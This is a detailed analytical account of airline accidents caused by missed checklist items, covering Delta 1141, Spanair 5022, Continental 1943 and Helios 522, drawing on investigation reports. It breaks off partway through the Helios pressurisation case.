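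He had a reason for not mentioning the light. Flight 1141 did not need the system for this takeoff, as he had said while reading the taxi checklist 20 minutes earlier. He associated the light with the air conditioning, and it indicated the flaps' position only because of how Boeing had wired the system. But Delta's procedures required him to tell the captain about every malfunction, and the other two pilots expected him to mention this one. The NTSB called the question "controversial" in its analysis, but its formal findings state that he should have reported the light.

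A report might not have saved the flight. About 17 seconds passed between the first officer's "power's set" and his call to raise the nose. In that time the captain would have had to either abandon the takeoff over an unexplained fault in a system he did not need or realize that the fault was connected to the flaps.

The stall warning was the last cue, and when it began the crew could still have survived the mistake. The NTSB calculated that full power within three seconds would have gained them 20 knots and more than 200 feet (60 m) before they reached the antenna they hit beyond the runway. Lowering the nose or moving the flap lever would have helped further. But the captain kept raising the nose, and called for full power only 0.6 seconds before the first impact. *The Nation* (1988), a Los Angeles Times column of news briefs, reported that he had told investigators he should have applied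 it much sooner. At the hearing he testified that he had already applied it when he called for it, but the NTSB did not accept this.

### The conversation and the finding on discipline

The US sterile cockpit rule forbids crews to do anything unrelated to the safe operation of the aircraft while it is taxiing. On Flight 1141 a flight attendant spent much of the taxi in the cockpit, and the conversation covered politics, the egrets beside the taxiway and the birds of Midway Island. The NTSB left 10 minutes and 22 seconds of it out of the transcript as irrelevant. At 8:47 the captain had to ask whether they should change radio frequency, and the first officer apologised, saying he had been talking to the flight attendant.

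The flight attendant left at 8:57:35, more than a minute before the crew reached the flap item, so she did not interrupt the response to it. The NTSB argued that the conversation reduced the crew's vigilance and used up time in which they might have noticed the flap setting. This is plausible but hard to prove, since a quiet crew could also have waited until the last minute to read the item.

The criticism of the captain was broader. He called for none of the checklists, although Delta required him to call for all of them on the ground, and the second officer started them unprompted. The first officer did most of the talking, and the captain did not stop him. The NTSB concluded that the captain was relying on the first officer's professionalism and never saw a need to check the flaps himself. It also said he gave no takeoff briefing, but he testified that he had given it before the recorder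 had power, which Delta's manual allowed.

The NTSB excused the second officer because his duty to monitor the other pilots' answers was vague and he had too many other tasks to do it. The official probable cause therefore names only the captain's and first officer's "inadequate cockpit discipline" and the failure of the takeoff alarm. Yet the NTSB also wrote in the report that it is "very easy" for crews to fall into answering by rote, and researchers dispute how much poor discipline explains such errors.

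### Delta, the FAA and a dissent

When investigators asked Delta's pilots, instructors and managers who was responsible for verifying the flaps, they got a variety of answers. The manual listed what the gauges and light should show, but did not require anyone except the first officer to look. He also set the flaps, so if he forgot them, the checklist depended on him to catch his own mistake. Delta's statement about its "established" practices leaves this weakness out.

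The FAA had warned Delta about such gaps a year earlier. In the summer of 1987, different Delta crews shut down both engines of a Boeing 767 after takeoff, strayed off course and nearly hit another airliner over the Atlantic, and landed at the wrong airport. An FAA team then inspected the airline and reported poor coordination and "lapses of discipline" in its cockpits. The team blamed a lack of clear guidance and recommended that Delta publish specific duties for each crew member. Delta replied that it left many parts of its procedures to the captain's discretion.

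Delta had not made that change when Flight 1141 crashed. The FAA's principal inspector for the airline testified that most of the problems broke no regulation, so he had to rely on his "salesmanship" to get them fixed. The NTSB found that Delta's slowness and the FAA's lack of firm action contributed to the accident.

The board approved the probable cause by four votes to one, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported. Jim Burnett, the dissenter, thought it was too lenient. He accepted the facts and findings, but argued in a written statement that Delta's management and the FAA had directly caused the crash. Both had known about the deficiencies and had the power to correct them. The FAA had promised immediate action in 1987, and Burnett wrote that "one year and one accident later is not immediate". He also objected to wording that linked Delta's delays to its rapid growth and merger,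 because he thought it presented a major airline as a victim of its circumstances.

Burnett's best evidence was how quickly Delta changed its checklist after the crash. The new version took effect less than six months later, on 20 February 1989, and assigned each item to particular crew members. The first officer still checked the flaps on the taxi checklist, but the captain and first officer then both had to verify them on the before-takeoff checklist. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require every airline's manual to state who must visually confirm each item, and that 727 crews test the takeoff alarm before every flight.

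## Spanair 5022, Madrid, August 2008: four chances to notice the flaps

Spanair Flight 5022 reached the runway at Madrid twice on 20 August 2008. The first time, its flaps were at 11°, as planned, but the crew turned back because of a faulty temperature reading. An hour later they returned with the flaps and slats retracted. The aircraft, an MD-82 like the one that crashed at Detroit in 1987, stalled as it left the ground, and 154 of the 172 people aboard died. The fullest account is the final report by Spain's Civil Aviation Accident and Incident Investigation Commission (CIAIAC), *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP* (2011). The commission identified four points at which the crew should have set the flaps or noticed that they were up.

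### The first departure and the return to the ramp

The flight to Gran Canaria was due to leave at 1:00 p.m. The tower cleared it for takeoff just before 1:25, but a minute and a half later the crew radioed, "Look, we have a slight problem," and said they had to leave the runway. The ram air temperature probe, a sensor on the outside of the fuselage that measures the outside air temperature, was overheating. The probe has an electric heater to keep ice off it in flight. The heater should be off on the ground, but it was on, and the reading climbed to 104°C when the air was about 28°C.

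The aircraft's computers use the probe's reading to calculate the thrust limit for takeoff. According to the crew's entry in the technical log, the falsely high temperature reading had lowered the limit to an engine pressure ratio (EPR) of 1.38. The crew later calculated an EPR of 1.95 for takeoff.

The captain called Spanair's maintenance control centre in Palma de Mallorca, which told him to reset the heater's circuit breaker. He had already tried that. Spanair authorised a replacement aircraft in case the mechanics had to ground this one, and the crew decided to wait for the mechanics' opinion. They parked at a remote stand at 1:42. The mechanics pulled the breaker, which cut power to the heater, and released the aircraft for flight.

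The stand had no external power supply for the air conditioning, and the cabin grew hot. The captain remarked on the long delay and on having to write up everything that had happened. CIAIAC inferred that he felt pressed to make up time, which fits his later actions. He answered several items on the before-start checklist before the first officer had read them. Later he called the controller himself to ask how long they would wait to taxi, although the radio was the first officer's job.

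The first officer was preoccupied with the autothrottle, which sets takeoff thrust automatically. The breaker the mechanics had pulled also powered the panel that supplies the autothrottle's thrust setting, so the autothrottle could not work for this takeoff. The breaker's label did not show this, and the mechanics probably had not realized it. The first officer raised the question five times, the last just before the takeoff run.

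Officially the crew were now preparing a new flight, but some of the cockpit was still set up for the old one. When the first officer asked for permission to start the engines, he called ground control by mistake, because the radio was still on the last frequency they had used. CIAIAC took this as a sign that the crew had not prepared the cockpit afresh. They may also have assumed that the flaps were still set, since they had set them earlier that day.

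The flight data recorder, which runs only while the parking brake is off, recorded 11° of flap from the start of the first taxi until the crew parked again, and 0° when they released the brake for the second taxi. The crew had raised the flaps in between, after setting the brake, although Spanair's procedures required them to do it before. Colleagues described the captain as meticulous and the first officer as serious and disciplined, and within the hour they had set the flaps correctly on the same aircraft. This makes the disrupted routine a more convincing explanation than general carelessness. But the surviving voice recording begins only at 1:51, so nobody knows how well the crew ran their checklists the first time.

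### The flap lever and the after-start checklist

The crew finished starting the engines at about 2:12. The first officer should then have moved the flap lever to 11° and watched the slat lights run through a short sequence until only a blue takeoff light remained on. The captain should have checked that a warning light for the slats stayed off. Then both pilots should have compared the lever with the flap gauge.

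The first officer never moved the lever, and investigators could not establish why. In interviews, Spanair's pilots said that the first officer normally set the flaps when the captain asked for them aloud, after the ground staff had signalled that they were clear. Their accounts of the procedure differed, and the operations manual did not say whether the captain had to ask. A first officer who had flown with this captain called him "the kind of pilot who asked for flaps", but the recording contains no such request. CIAIAC reasoned that the first officer did not act because he lacked the cue he was used to, and that his worry about the autothrottle may have kept him from noticing. Delta 1141's first officer may also have lost the cue that normally prompted him to set the flaps.

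The after-start checklist should have exposed the omission minutes later. The first officer read eight of its nine items, but before he could read the last, flaps and slats, the captain asked him to request permission to taxi. While they waited for an answer, the pilots worked out their thrust setting and talked again about whether to use the autothrottle. They did not return to the checklist.

The captain, who was supposed to be taking part in the check, interrupted it himself. His request was less pressing than a call from the tower would have been, and it could have waited a few seconds. The first officer did not tell him that they had an item left.

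The design of the checklist made the slip easier. After the Detroit crash, researchers had advised airlines to put critical items near the top of a list, where an interruption is less likely to cut them off, and to end each list with a call that it was complete. Spanair had put the flaps last on this list and required no closing call, though it added one to its checklists after the accident. Even without the interruption, the crew would have answered "set and checked", the kind of wording that Degani and Wiener had warned against.

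### The briefing that the crew left out

The crew began to taxi at 2:14 and read the taxi checklist a minute and a half later. Its eighth and last item was the takeoff briefing, in which they were to review the takeoff speeds, the thrust, the flaps and any restrictions caused by inoperative equipment.

The first officer read out the briefing item, but no briefing followed. In its account of the flight, CIAIAC wrote only that the captain's reply could not be heard on the recording. In its analysis, it concluded that the crew had not done the item at all. Lacagnina (2012) wrote in *Lift Deficit*, a later summary of the case, that the first officer called out 11° of flap during the briefing, but CIAIAC quoted those words only from the final check before takeoff.

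The commission suggested that the captain saw no need to repeat the briefing he had given before the first departure. But he had more reason than usual to repeat it, because the mechanics had changed the state of the aircraft. Another briefing would have required both pilots to talk about the flaps, and a proper review of the pulled breaker might also have settled the first officer's question about the autothrottle.

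The same checklist also contained a less obvious clue. Its fifth item covered a system that adds thrust to one engine if the other fails during takeoff. A green "ready" light shows that the system is armed, but it cannot come on unless the slats are extended, so it was very probably out. The commission did not count this clue among the four missed chances. To use it, a pilot would have had to know that an unlit thrust light could mean retracted slats. Delta 1141's second officer had faced a similar puzzle when the arming light for an air-conditioning function stayed dark.

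An off-duty flight attendant was travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, and the pilots chatted with her during the taxi, first about the probe and later about other recent events. The American sterile cockpit rule would have forbidden this conversation, but its European counterpart did not explicitly cover taxiing. CIAIAC thought the talk left the first officer with less attention for his instruments, although nothing links a particular remark to a particular omission.

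### The recited "final items"

The last checklist, called "takeoff imminent", ended with a group of final items. The first officer went through them as the captain turned the aircraft onto the runway. "Final items, we have, sorry, eight, eleven, aligned, eleven, stowed," he said.

"Eight" was the position of the aircraft's centre of gravity, and the first "eleven" was the planned flap setting. The crew dial both figures into a small panel. The second "eleven" should have come from the flap gauge and the scale beside the flap lever, which showed the actual setting. A pilot who read both settings would have found that the planned one was 11 and the actual one was 0, but the first officer gave the planned figure twice.

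Only the last of the four failures involved a wrong answer. The first officer mentioned the flaps himself but did not report their actual setting. The first failure was a forgotten action, and in the second and third nobody got as far as asking about the flaps.

The recording cannot show whether he answered from memory without looking at the gauge, or looked at it and saw the figure he expected. CIAIAC used both explanations. It concluded that he had not reviewed the instruments, and elsewhere said he had gone through the values from memory. But it also called him highly vulnerable to expectation bias, the tendency to see what one is used to seeing, because he did these checks almost automatically. The Aviation Safety Network gives the commission's finding as "not a real check", which fits either explanation.

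The captain should have been comparing the answers with the controls, but he was steering onto the runway and had to look outside. Spanair's checklist also did not require him to reply, so the last check of the flaps depended on the pilot who had forgotten to set them. Investigators had found the same weakness at Delta twenty years earlier.

### How investigators knew the flaps were up

The first officer's words were evidence that the flaps were at 11°, so the commission had to show that he was wrong. The data recorder showed 0° throughout the second taxi and the takeoff. A sensor fault was unlikely to explain this, because the flaps on each wing have their own sensor, and both would have had to fail and give the same false reading. The gauge uses the same sensors, so for the first officer to have seen 11° on it, both would have had to send it 11° while the recorder received 0°.

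The slat data provided independent evidence of the flap lever's position. When an MD-82 approaches a stall with its slats partly extended, as they are with 11° of flap, a computer extends them fully. While they move, their position briefly disagrees with that of the lever, and the flight data recorder registers the disagreement. Flight 5022 stalled, but its recorder registered no disagreement. The automatic extension does not work when the lever is in the "up" position, so the lever must have been up.

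Investigators also found evidence in the wreckage that the flaps and slats were not set for takeoff. A pin on the flap lever had struck the bottom of the "up" slot hard enough to leave a clear mark that ordinary use could not have made. Laboratory staff examined the bulbs from the slat indicator and found that the takeoff and automatic-extension lights were both off on impact. Both should have been on if the slats had been set for takeoff.

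### Ten seconds in the air

The crew pushed the throttles forward at 2:23:10, and no takeoff warning sounded then or later. About twelve seconds after releasing the brakes, they remarked that the autothrottle was not working and set the thrust by hand. They had half expected this because of the pulled breaker. But the autothrottle's takeoff mode also will not engage with the flap lever up, so the retracted flaps would have caused the same problem even if the breaker had been in.

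The acceleration was normal, and the crew called "rotate" at 157 knots. As the main wheels left the runway at 2:24:14, the stick shaker, the stall horn and a synthetic voice saying "stall" began together. The shaker is meant to start 3 to 10 knots above the stall speed, before the other warnings. The commission concluded that the aircraft was already stalled when it left the ground.

Neither pilot recognised the stall. The first officer said "engine failure" as a question, and a second later the captain asked loudly how to turn off the voice. One of them pulled the throttles back for about a second, perhaps thinking of stopping on the remaining runway, and then pushed them fully forward. The nose rose to 18.3° and the aircraft rolled up to 32° to the right. That bank raised its stall speed from 160 knots in level flight to 172, and it was flying at no more than about 168. It reached 40 feet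 (12 m), came down beside the runway ten seconds after lifting off, ran down a slope and burned. All six crew members and 148 passengers died, and the 18 survivors were seriously injured.

CIAIAC calculated that the aircraft could have flown, even without flaps, if the crew had kept the wings level and the nose below about 12° or 13°. Moving the flap lever would have helped more, because extending the slats to their middle position lowers the stall speed by 30 knots. In 2005 a Boeing 737 took off from Washington without flaps, and the crew regained control after the first officer moved the flap lever at 100 feet.

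The Madrid crew had little chance of reaching that diagnosis. Their training did not include stalls in a takeoff configuration, and neither Boeing's recovery procedure nor the rules required them to check the flap lever. They practised engine failures regularly, which may be why the first officer thought of one. No takeoff warning had sounded, so they had no reason to doubt the flaps. With the flaps up, the pull on the control column that normally raises an MD-82's nose raises it too far, so a normal rotation made the stall worse.

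### Relay R2-5: how a hot probe can mean a dead warning

The aircraft's two faults, the overheating probe and the silent takeoff warning, involve systems that share a component. An MD-82 senses that it is on the ground through switches in its nose gear, which close when the aircraft's weight compresses the strut. The closed switches complete a circuit that energises a group of relays, which are electrically operated switches. In each relay, current through a coil pulls a metal arm one way, and a spring pushes it back when the current stops.

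Relay R2-5 has four sets of contacts, each for a different system. On the ground, one set enables the takeoff warning and another keeps the probe heater off. In flight, the relay's arm springs back, which turns the heater on and disables the warning. A relay stuck in its flight position while the aircraft is on the ground would therefore heat the probe and disable the warning.

| Relay R2-5 with the aircraft on the ground | Probe heater | Takeoff warning |
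|---|---|---|
| Working normally | Off | Available |
| Coil or its power supply dead, all contacts in the flight position | On | Disabled |
| Heater contacts stuck together, the rest free to move | On | Available |

The NTSB reproduced the second condition on a similar aircraft, an MD-88, in Washington. Investigators disconnected the relay's power, left the flaps and slats wrongly set and advanced the throttles. The takeoff warning did not sound. The only abnormal reading in the cockpit was a high probe temperature, and a crew could hardly have guessed from it that the warning had failed.

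A laboratory examined the relay from the wreckage three times. In June 2009, X-rays and a scan found no defect, and the tests did not reproduce the heater fault. In October 2010, technicians opened the casing and clamped pairs of contacts together, and the other contacts still worked normally. In March 2011, a study of the metal showed that the heater contacts had fused and later separated, but did not show when. A weak weld that vibration could break would explain why the overheating came and went. Such a weld would also put the relay in the last row of the table, where the takeoff warning is unaffected.

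A single fault could have disabled both systems only if the relay's coil or its power supply had failed, and CIAIAC ruled out both. The coil worked in the laboratory. R2-5 also passes power to other relays, including one that controls the left engine's idling speed. Without that power, the left engine would have idled about 15 percent faster than the right one, but the data recorder showed the two idling at similar speeds. A warning light for the stall system should also have come on, and the pilots and mechanics looking for a fault in that cockpit would very likely have noticed it.

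Service records still gave reason to suspect the relay. Of 90 valid cases of probe overheating that Boeing collected between 2000 and 2008, operators traced 72 to R2-5. Lacagnina reports that Boeing also knew of 13 cases in which replacing the relay had fixed a failed takeoff warning, and four in which it had fixed both the warning and the overheating. The relay could therefore disable the warning on other MD-80s, but the tests do not show that it did so at Madrid.

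The commission also ruled out a loss of power to the warning unit. At Detroit, the recording had pointed to that fault because one of the two synthetic "stall" voices was missing. At Madrid the two voices produced an echo, which showed that both were working. One of them shares a power supply with the takeoff warning, so that supply had power. Two possible causes remained that nobody could test. One was a broken wire leading to or from the relay's warning contacts, but the fire had destroyed much of the wiring. The other was a failure of the small switches that sense the throttles' movement, but the impact had wrecked the part of the cockpit that held them. The commission therefore stated that it could not reliably establish why the warning had failed.

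Testing the takeoff warning at Madrid might have revealed that it had failed, though it could also have failed after the test. After Detroit, the manufacturer had advised airlines to test the warning before every flight, but Spanair required this only before the first flight of the day. The crew had probably tested it at Barcelona that morning, and it had probably worked, since they were not allowed to depart otherwise. The probe was also behaving normally then. None of the overheating episodes on this aircraft occurred before the first flight of a day, so if an intermittent relay fault was causing them and also disabling the warning, Spanair's crews were testing the warning only when it worked.

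### What the mechanics did about the probe

The probe had overheated on the ground five times in the two days before the accident. One crew did not notice, and another missed it twice before noticing it. The fault was easy to overlook because air flowing past the probe cooled it as the aircraft picked up speed. Crews recorded only the last two episodes in the technical log.

Mechanics tried to find the cause twice. At Madrid on 19 August, one of them reset the breaker, felt the probe with his hand and simulated flight by cutting power to the ground-sensing relays. The heater behaved correctly. That night in Barcelona, another mechanic ran the tests in the maintenance manual, and the system passed. Neither searched Spanair's database, where they would have found a similar case from May 2008 that the airline had fixed by replacing R2-5. The manufacturer's manual had a procedure for tracing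 the fault when a heater failed to heat in flight, but none for a heater that heated on the ground.

On the day of the accident, the mechanics consulted the minimum equipment list, which specifies what may be out of order when an aircraft departs. It allowed the aircraft to fly with the probe heater "inoperative" if the crew expected no icing, and none was likely over Spain in August. Pulling the breaker made the heater inoperative and removed the symptom, but left its cause unexplained.

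The FAA, Boeing and Spain's aviation safety agency disagreed with CIAIAC about whether that entry applied. They considered the heater operative as long as it heated, even if it came on at the wrong time. CIAIAC argued that the heater was meant to heat the probe in flight and stay off on the ground, so a heater running at the stand was malfunctioning. CIAIAC's reading makes more sense for safety, because a heater that comes on at the wrong time can indicate a fault in whatever controls it.

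The commission judged the mechanics' analysis incomplete, but did not claim that better work would have prevented the crash. Pulling the breaker had no effect on the takeoff warning. Replacing the relay might have fixed the probe without restoring the warning, if the warning had failed for another reason. The probe's entry in the equipment list also gave the mechanics no reason to test the takeoff warning, although the entry for an unrelated parking-brake indicator required that test.

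### The pilots' college objects

In March 2012, Spain's official college of commercial pilots (COPAC) published *Revisión Independiente Informe CIAIAC A-032/2008*, which called the commission's work inconsistent and of little value for preventing accidents. The reviewers had only the commission's published text to work from and no access to the physical evidence.

They complained that the commission had not published a transcript of the cockpit voice recording. This objection is sound, and it directly affects the account of the four missed checks, because readers have only the passages the commission chose to quote or paraphrase. They can't compare the inaudible reply in its account of the takeoff briefing with its later conclusion that the crew skipped the item. They also can't judge for themselves how long the first officer took over the final items, which was important evidence in the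 Delta 1141 case.

COPAC also argued that the crash would never have happened if the takeoff warning had sounded. It cited confidential reports to NASA about attempted takeoffs without flaps, in which every crew that heard the alarm had stopped or corrected the setting. The commission cited 52 reports from the same database in which an alarm had sounded and no accident followed, and it named the missing alarm as a contributing factor. A working alarm would probably have saved Flight 5022, but "never" is too strong. The reports come from pilots who chose to write in, and the crew of LAPA 3142 had continued their takeoff with the alarm sounding.

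COPAC dismissed the commission's simulations as "totally invalid" (*totalmente inválidas*), because nobody had certified the MD-80 to take off without flaps or trained the pilots to try it. But a simulation can still estimate how the aircraft would behave in a takeoff that the crew should not have attempted. The commission acknowledged that its results assumed level wings and that it could not reproduce the rolling that made the real stall hard to control. COPAC is right that the crew had no preparation for the situation. The commission agreed, and recommended training in takeoff stalls.

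COPAC wrote that the captain could not have asked for another aircraft, because the equipment list that the authorities had approved for Spanair limited his power to refuse one that the mechanics had released. The record partly supports this. Spanair had authorised a replacement, but only if the mechanics grounded the first aircraft, and they did not. But nothing on the recording suggests that the captain wanted to refuse. He accepted the mechanics' proposal, and the commission noted that he did not ask how the pulled breaker would affect other systems.

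The aircraft's airworthiness certificate had expired on 22 July, and the authorities had extended it for a month without an inspection. COPAC fairly pointed out that the commission never explained why the inspection could not take place on time. But COPAC was wrong to say that investigators had not assessed the technical log. They had traced each overheating episode, analysed six months of entries, and found that 76 percent cited no maintenance instructions.

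COPAC had a stronger case on flight data monitoring, the routine analysis of recorded flights to find faults and departures from procedure. European rules required it, but Spanair's programme was not fully working on its MD-80s, and the commission treated the problems as normal for a new programme. A working programme might have shown that crews were setting off takeoff warnings or not following procedures. It probably would not have detected the hot probe in time, because the recorded episodes began only two days before the crash.

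The college's remaining complaint was that the commission had been slow to report on an earlier flight. In June 2007, an MD-83 took off from Lanzarote with its flaps and slats retracted, and its takeoff warning did not sound. The commission did not publish its report on that flight until October 2009, fourteen months after the Madrid crash.

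## Continental 1943 and Helios 522: a skipped hydraulics item and a misread pressurisation switch

The crews at Dallas and Madrid took off without flaps, but pilots can miss other controls at other stages of a flight. On 19 February 1996, a Continental Airlines DC-9 landed at Houston with its wheels up after the captain skipped the hydraulics item on a checklist during the descent. On 14 August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 climbed out of Cyprus with its cabin pressure control in the wrong mode, and all 121 people aboard died. In both cockpits, a horn sounded while the crew still had time to act, but each captain misunderstood it.

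### One line missing from seven

Continental Flight 1943 was flying from Washington to Houston with 82 passengers and five crew. The first officer was at the controls, so the captain read the checklists and worked the switches. According to the NTSB's *Wheels-Up Landing, Continental Airlines Flight 1943* (1997), as they descended through 19,000 feet (5,800 m), the first officer called for the in-range checklist, which prepares the aircraft for approach. The captain went through it in about half a minute.

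| In-range checklist item | On the cockpit voice recording |
|---|---|
| 1. Fuel boost pumps, quantity | Captain mentions it |
| 2. No smoking and seat belt signs | Captain mentions it |
| 3. Flight instruments, altimeters | Captain mentions it, first officer answers "checked set" |
| 4. Hydraulics | Nothing |
| 5. Shoulder harness | Captain mentions it, first officer answers "on" |
| 6. Approach briefing | Captain mentions it |
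| 7. Sterile cockpit light | Captain mentions it |

The hydraulics item covered three actions. Each engine on a DC-9 drives a hydraulic pump, and crews run both pumps at low pressure, 1,500 pounds per square inch, for most of the flight. Before landing, the captain had to turn the two pump switches from LOW to HI, which doubles the pressure, then switch on two backup pumps and check the gauges. After the accident, investigators found the engine pumps still at LOW and the backup pumps off.

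Continental taught its pilots to set the controls in a flow and then confirm them with the checklist, so the captain had missed the switches twice. The checklist was also a weak second check because the pilot who read an item answered it himself, except for the altimeters, which both pilots had to answer. The company's manual made both pilots responsible for checking every control, but the first officer did not notice that an item was missing between the two he had answered. At Madrid the first officer had recited a flap setting that someone could have disputed, but on this flight nobody gave any answer for the skipped item.

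The NTSB considered and rejected three explanations for the omission. Nobody had interrupted the captain, and he did not pause between the items before and after the skipped one. His card was folded into quarters, and a fold crossed this checklist between the last two items, but he mentioned both. Some Continental first officers worked the hydraulic switches even while flying, because the switches were on their side of the panel, but the captain said he did not expect his first officers to do so. Even if he had, that would explain only why he didn't touch the switches, not why he also failed to call out the item.

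The board never found out why the captain missed an item on a short list. The crews at Dallas and Madrid had long delays and disrupted routines, but his descent was quiet. He had 17,500 flying hours, but only about 220 as a DC-9 captain, and he told investigators that he flew the type too seldom to feel comfortable in it.

Other pilots had made the same mistake. Several DC-9 pilots remembered flights when nobody had set the pumps for landing. In February 1995 the first officer of an MD-80, a later version of the DC-9, reported to NASA's confidential reporting system that the nose wheel would not lower and lock because the crew had not done the in-range checklist. The captain said he had made this mistake before.

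In a 1997 recommendation letter, the NTSB treated the omission as a matter of checklist design. Its accident report called for airlines to move hydraulics to the top of the list and have both pilots verify the switches and pressures aloud. The first change follows Degani and Wiener's advice to put critical items first, but it fits this case poorly, because the captain read three more items after the one he missed. The second is more promising, because a first officer who expects to be asked about hydraulic pressure has a reason to notice if the captain skips the question.

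The manufacturer also offered the MD-80 with on-off pump switches, and 126 aircraft in service had them. These switches have no LOW setting, so a crew can't leave the pumps in it.

### Slats without flaps

When hydraulic pressure on a DC-9 is low, a valve in each system reserves the fluid for parts that work at low pressure, including the slats. The flaps, landing gear, brakes and nosewheel steering need at least 2,000 psi. At 8:59 the first officer asked for slats and 5° of flap. The captain moved the handle, but the pressure was low, so only the slats came out. He felt them extend, and the first officer saw the blue light that confirms it.

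"Slats are going to five," the captain said, and the slats did move, but the flaps did not. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Flight Crew's Failure to Perform Landing Checklist Results in DC-9 Wheels-up Landing* (1997) changed "slats" to "flaps" when quoting this, presumably because 5° was a flap setting.

When Continental repeated the approach in a simulator, a master caution light and a low hydraulic pressure light came on for a few seconds as the slats extended, and the flap gauge stayed at zero. Neither pilot reacted to these signs on the real flight. The captain was talking about whether the weather would clear in time for his tennis, which broke the sterile cockpit rule, and the NTSB thought his attention was outside the cockpit. The first officer was unsure how long the controller wanted them to keep their speed up. The slat light may also have reassured him that the system was working.

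About a minute later the first officer asked for 15° of flap, saw that the gauge still read zero and touched it to show the captain. The captain checked that he had set the flap handle to 15°, but the gauge showed the flaps' actual position. The NTSB concluded that both pilots now knew the flaps had not moved. Neither connected this with the hydraulic pumps. They had never met the problem before, and Continental's manuals did not explicitly state that the flaps and landing gear would stay up with the pumps at LOW.

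### The last minute at Houston

Without flaps the aircraft did not slow down. It flew from the outer marker, a radio beacon on the approach path, to the runway in about 75 seconds instead of 115. During roughly 20 of those seconds, the first officer called for the landing gear, the landing checklist and then 25°, 40° and 50° of flap. The checklist began with the gear, and both pilots had to confirm that it was down with three green lights showing. The captain never started the checklist. The NTSB thought the rapid calls for more flap had probably interrupted him.

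Most of the other signs that the wheels were up were things that did not happen. The green lights stayed dark, and because nothing had moved, so did the red lights that show the gear in transit and the amber light for its doors. The cockpit did not get noisier, as it does when the nose gear drops into the airflow. The NTSB observed that people find it harder to detect a missing cue than an abnormal one.

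The landing gear warning horn sounded almost continuously from 46 seconds before touchdown. The first officer said he never heard it. The captain heard it briefly and thought he had set it off by selecting 25° of flap before the wheels had finished extending. On a DC-9, the horn sounds whenever a pilot pulls the throttles back to idle with the wheels up, which is often harmless, so pilots can come to treat the horn as a nuisance. But the horn also sounds when the flap handle is beyond 15° and the wheels are not locked down, and pilots cannot then silence it with the cutoff button.

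Nineteen seconds before touchdown, the ground proximity warning system, an alarm for aircraft dangerously close to the ground, sounded "whoop whoop pull up" three times. A newer model could announce "too low gear" or "too low flaps". After the crew of one of its Boeing 727s forgot to lower the landing gear at Chicago in 1993, Continental told the NTSB it would consider fitting the newer model, but 53 of its aircraft still had the old one in January 1997.

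The newer model may not have helped Flight 1943. The unit on this aircraft sensed the positions of the gear and flap handles, and the crew had moved both for landing. A newer unit wired the same way would not have detected a gear fault. The captain thought the alarm had sounded because they were descending too fast, and he may have been right.

Continental's rules required the crew to go around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away, if such an alarm continued below 200 feet or the approach was not stable by 500 feet. This applied even if they did not know the alarm's cause. At 504 feet the aircraft was flying at 216 knots (400 km/h), 84 knots above its target. The first officer asked, "Want to take it around?" and the captain replied, "No, that's alright." The captain took the controls 12 seconds before the aircraft hit the runway at 193 knots. It slid 6,850 feet (2,088 m)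 and stopped on the grass. Twelve passengers had minor injuries, and the aircraft was beyond economic repair.

The first officer had some reason to ask instead of insist. In 1994 Continental had taken him off flying duty for 60 days, partly because a captain complained that the first officer had questioned his authority. A psychiatrist found nothing wrong with him. He told investigators that he had since practised "captain management", constantly working out what each captain really wanted. He also said that tiredness had affected his decisions. Like the first officer of Air Florida 90, he voiced a doubt and left the decision to the captain.

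The NTSB named the captain's decision to continue the approach as the probable cause, and listed the missed hydraulics item and the unread landing checklist as contributing factors. That ranking is sensible, because going around would have given the crew time to find either mistake. The board also faulted Continental and the FAA for not making sure that pilots followed procedures. Early in 1994, FAA inspectors had seen some Continental crews depart from their checklists. Researchers who flew with the airline after the accident saw crews running checklists from memory and failing to finish them properly after interruptions. However, the FAA found no such lapses on 14 flights in the summer of 1995.

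### The pressure test at Larnaca

On Flight 1943 a pilot failed to move a switch that crews move on every flight, whereas Helios Flight 522 crashed because of a switch that crews rarely need to touch. Greece's Air Accident Investigation and Aviation Safety Board (AAIASB) published the main account of the Helios crash, *Helios Airways Flight HCY522* (2006).

Airliners fly in air too thin to breathe for long, so they keep the cabin at a higher pressure. Pilots measure that pressure as cabin altitude, the height at which the outside air would have the same pressure. A 737 normally keeps its cabin altitude at or below 8,000 feet (2,440 m), even at its maximum height of 37,000 feet. The air-conditioning units feed air in at a steady rate, and an outflow valve near the tail lets it out. A computer opens and closes the valve when the pressurisation selector is at AUTO, but the pilots have to move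 it themselves with a toggle switch when the selector is at MAN (manual).

The aircraft arrived at Larnaca from London at 4:25 a.m. Its cabin crew had reported ice around the rear right-hand door and loud bangs during the flight. Eight months earlier, engineers had adjusted the same door after the aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure. An engineer inspected the door and pressurised the cabin on the ground to listen for leaks. To keep the valve shut during the test, he turned the selector to MAN. He found no leak and released the aircraft at 6:15.

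The engineer said he had turned the selector back to AUTO as the last of the pressure drained away. The AAIASB concluded that the selector was at MAN when the pilots did their checks. In the wreckage, it pointed about 7 mm beyond the MAN mark, and Boeing's laboratory attributed the damage to the impact. The outflow valve's control arm had stopped 8 mm short of its closed position.

The wreckage can't show when someone last moved the selector, and a pilot might have turned it during the emergency. But the cabin failed to hold pressure from the start of the climb, and investigators found no earlier defect in the air supply or the doors. Unlike the engineer's account, a selector left at MAN since the test explains both facts.

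### Three looks at the panel

The first direct cause the AAIASB listed was that the pilots did not recognise the selector's position during the preflight procedure, the before-start checklist and the after-takeoff checklist. There is no recording of what they said each time, because the cockpit voice recorder kept only the last 30 minutes of a flight of nearly three hours, which the investigators called "insufficient", according to *B733, en-route, northwest of Athens Greece, 2005*. Any explanation of the three misses therefore has to come from the panel, the procedures and the pilots' habits.

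The pilots were supposed to set the panel during the preflight procedure, whatever the engineers had done to it. But manual control on a 737 is mainly a backup, so a pilot can go a long time without finding the selector anywhere except AUTO. He gets used to passing over it, and may look at the knob and see the position he expects.

The panel did show the mode. Two amber lights indicated a failure of the automatic control and a descent begun too early, and two green lights indicated the alternate automatic mode and manual mode. Nothing had failed, so the crew would have seen only the green light marked MANUAL. Pilots often look for a green light as a sign that something is correctly set, as with the slats on a 727, so the colour gave the crew little reason to stop even though the mode was wrong.

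Their one other clue was the technical log, where the engineer had written that he had pressurised the cabin to its maximum but had not mentioned the selector. He could hardly have done the test without using that panel, but a pilot who read the entry would have had to work out that he had moved the pressurisation controls and might not have moved them back. The Spanair crew faced the same kind of problem after a mechanic pulled a circuit breaker.

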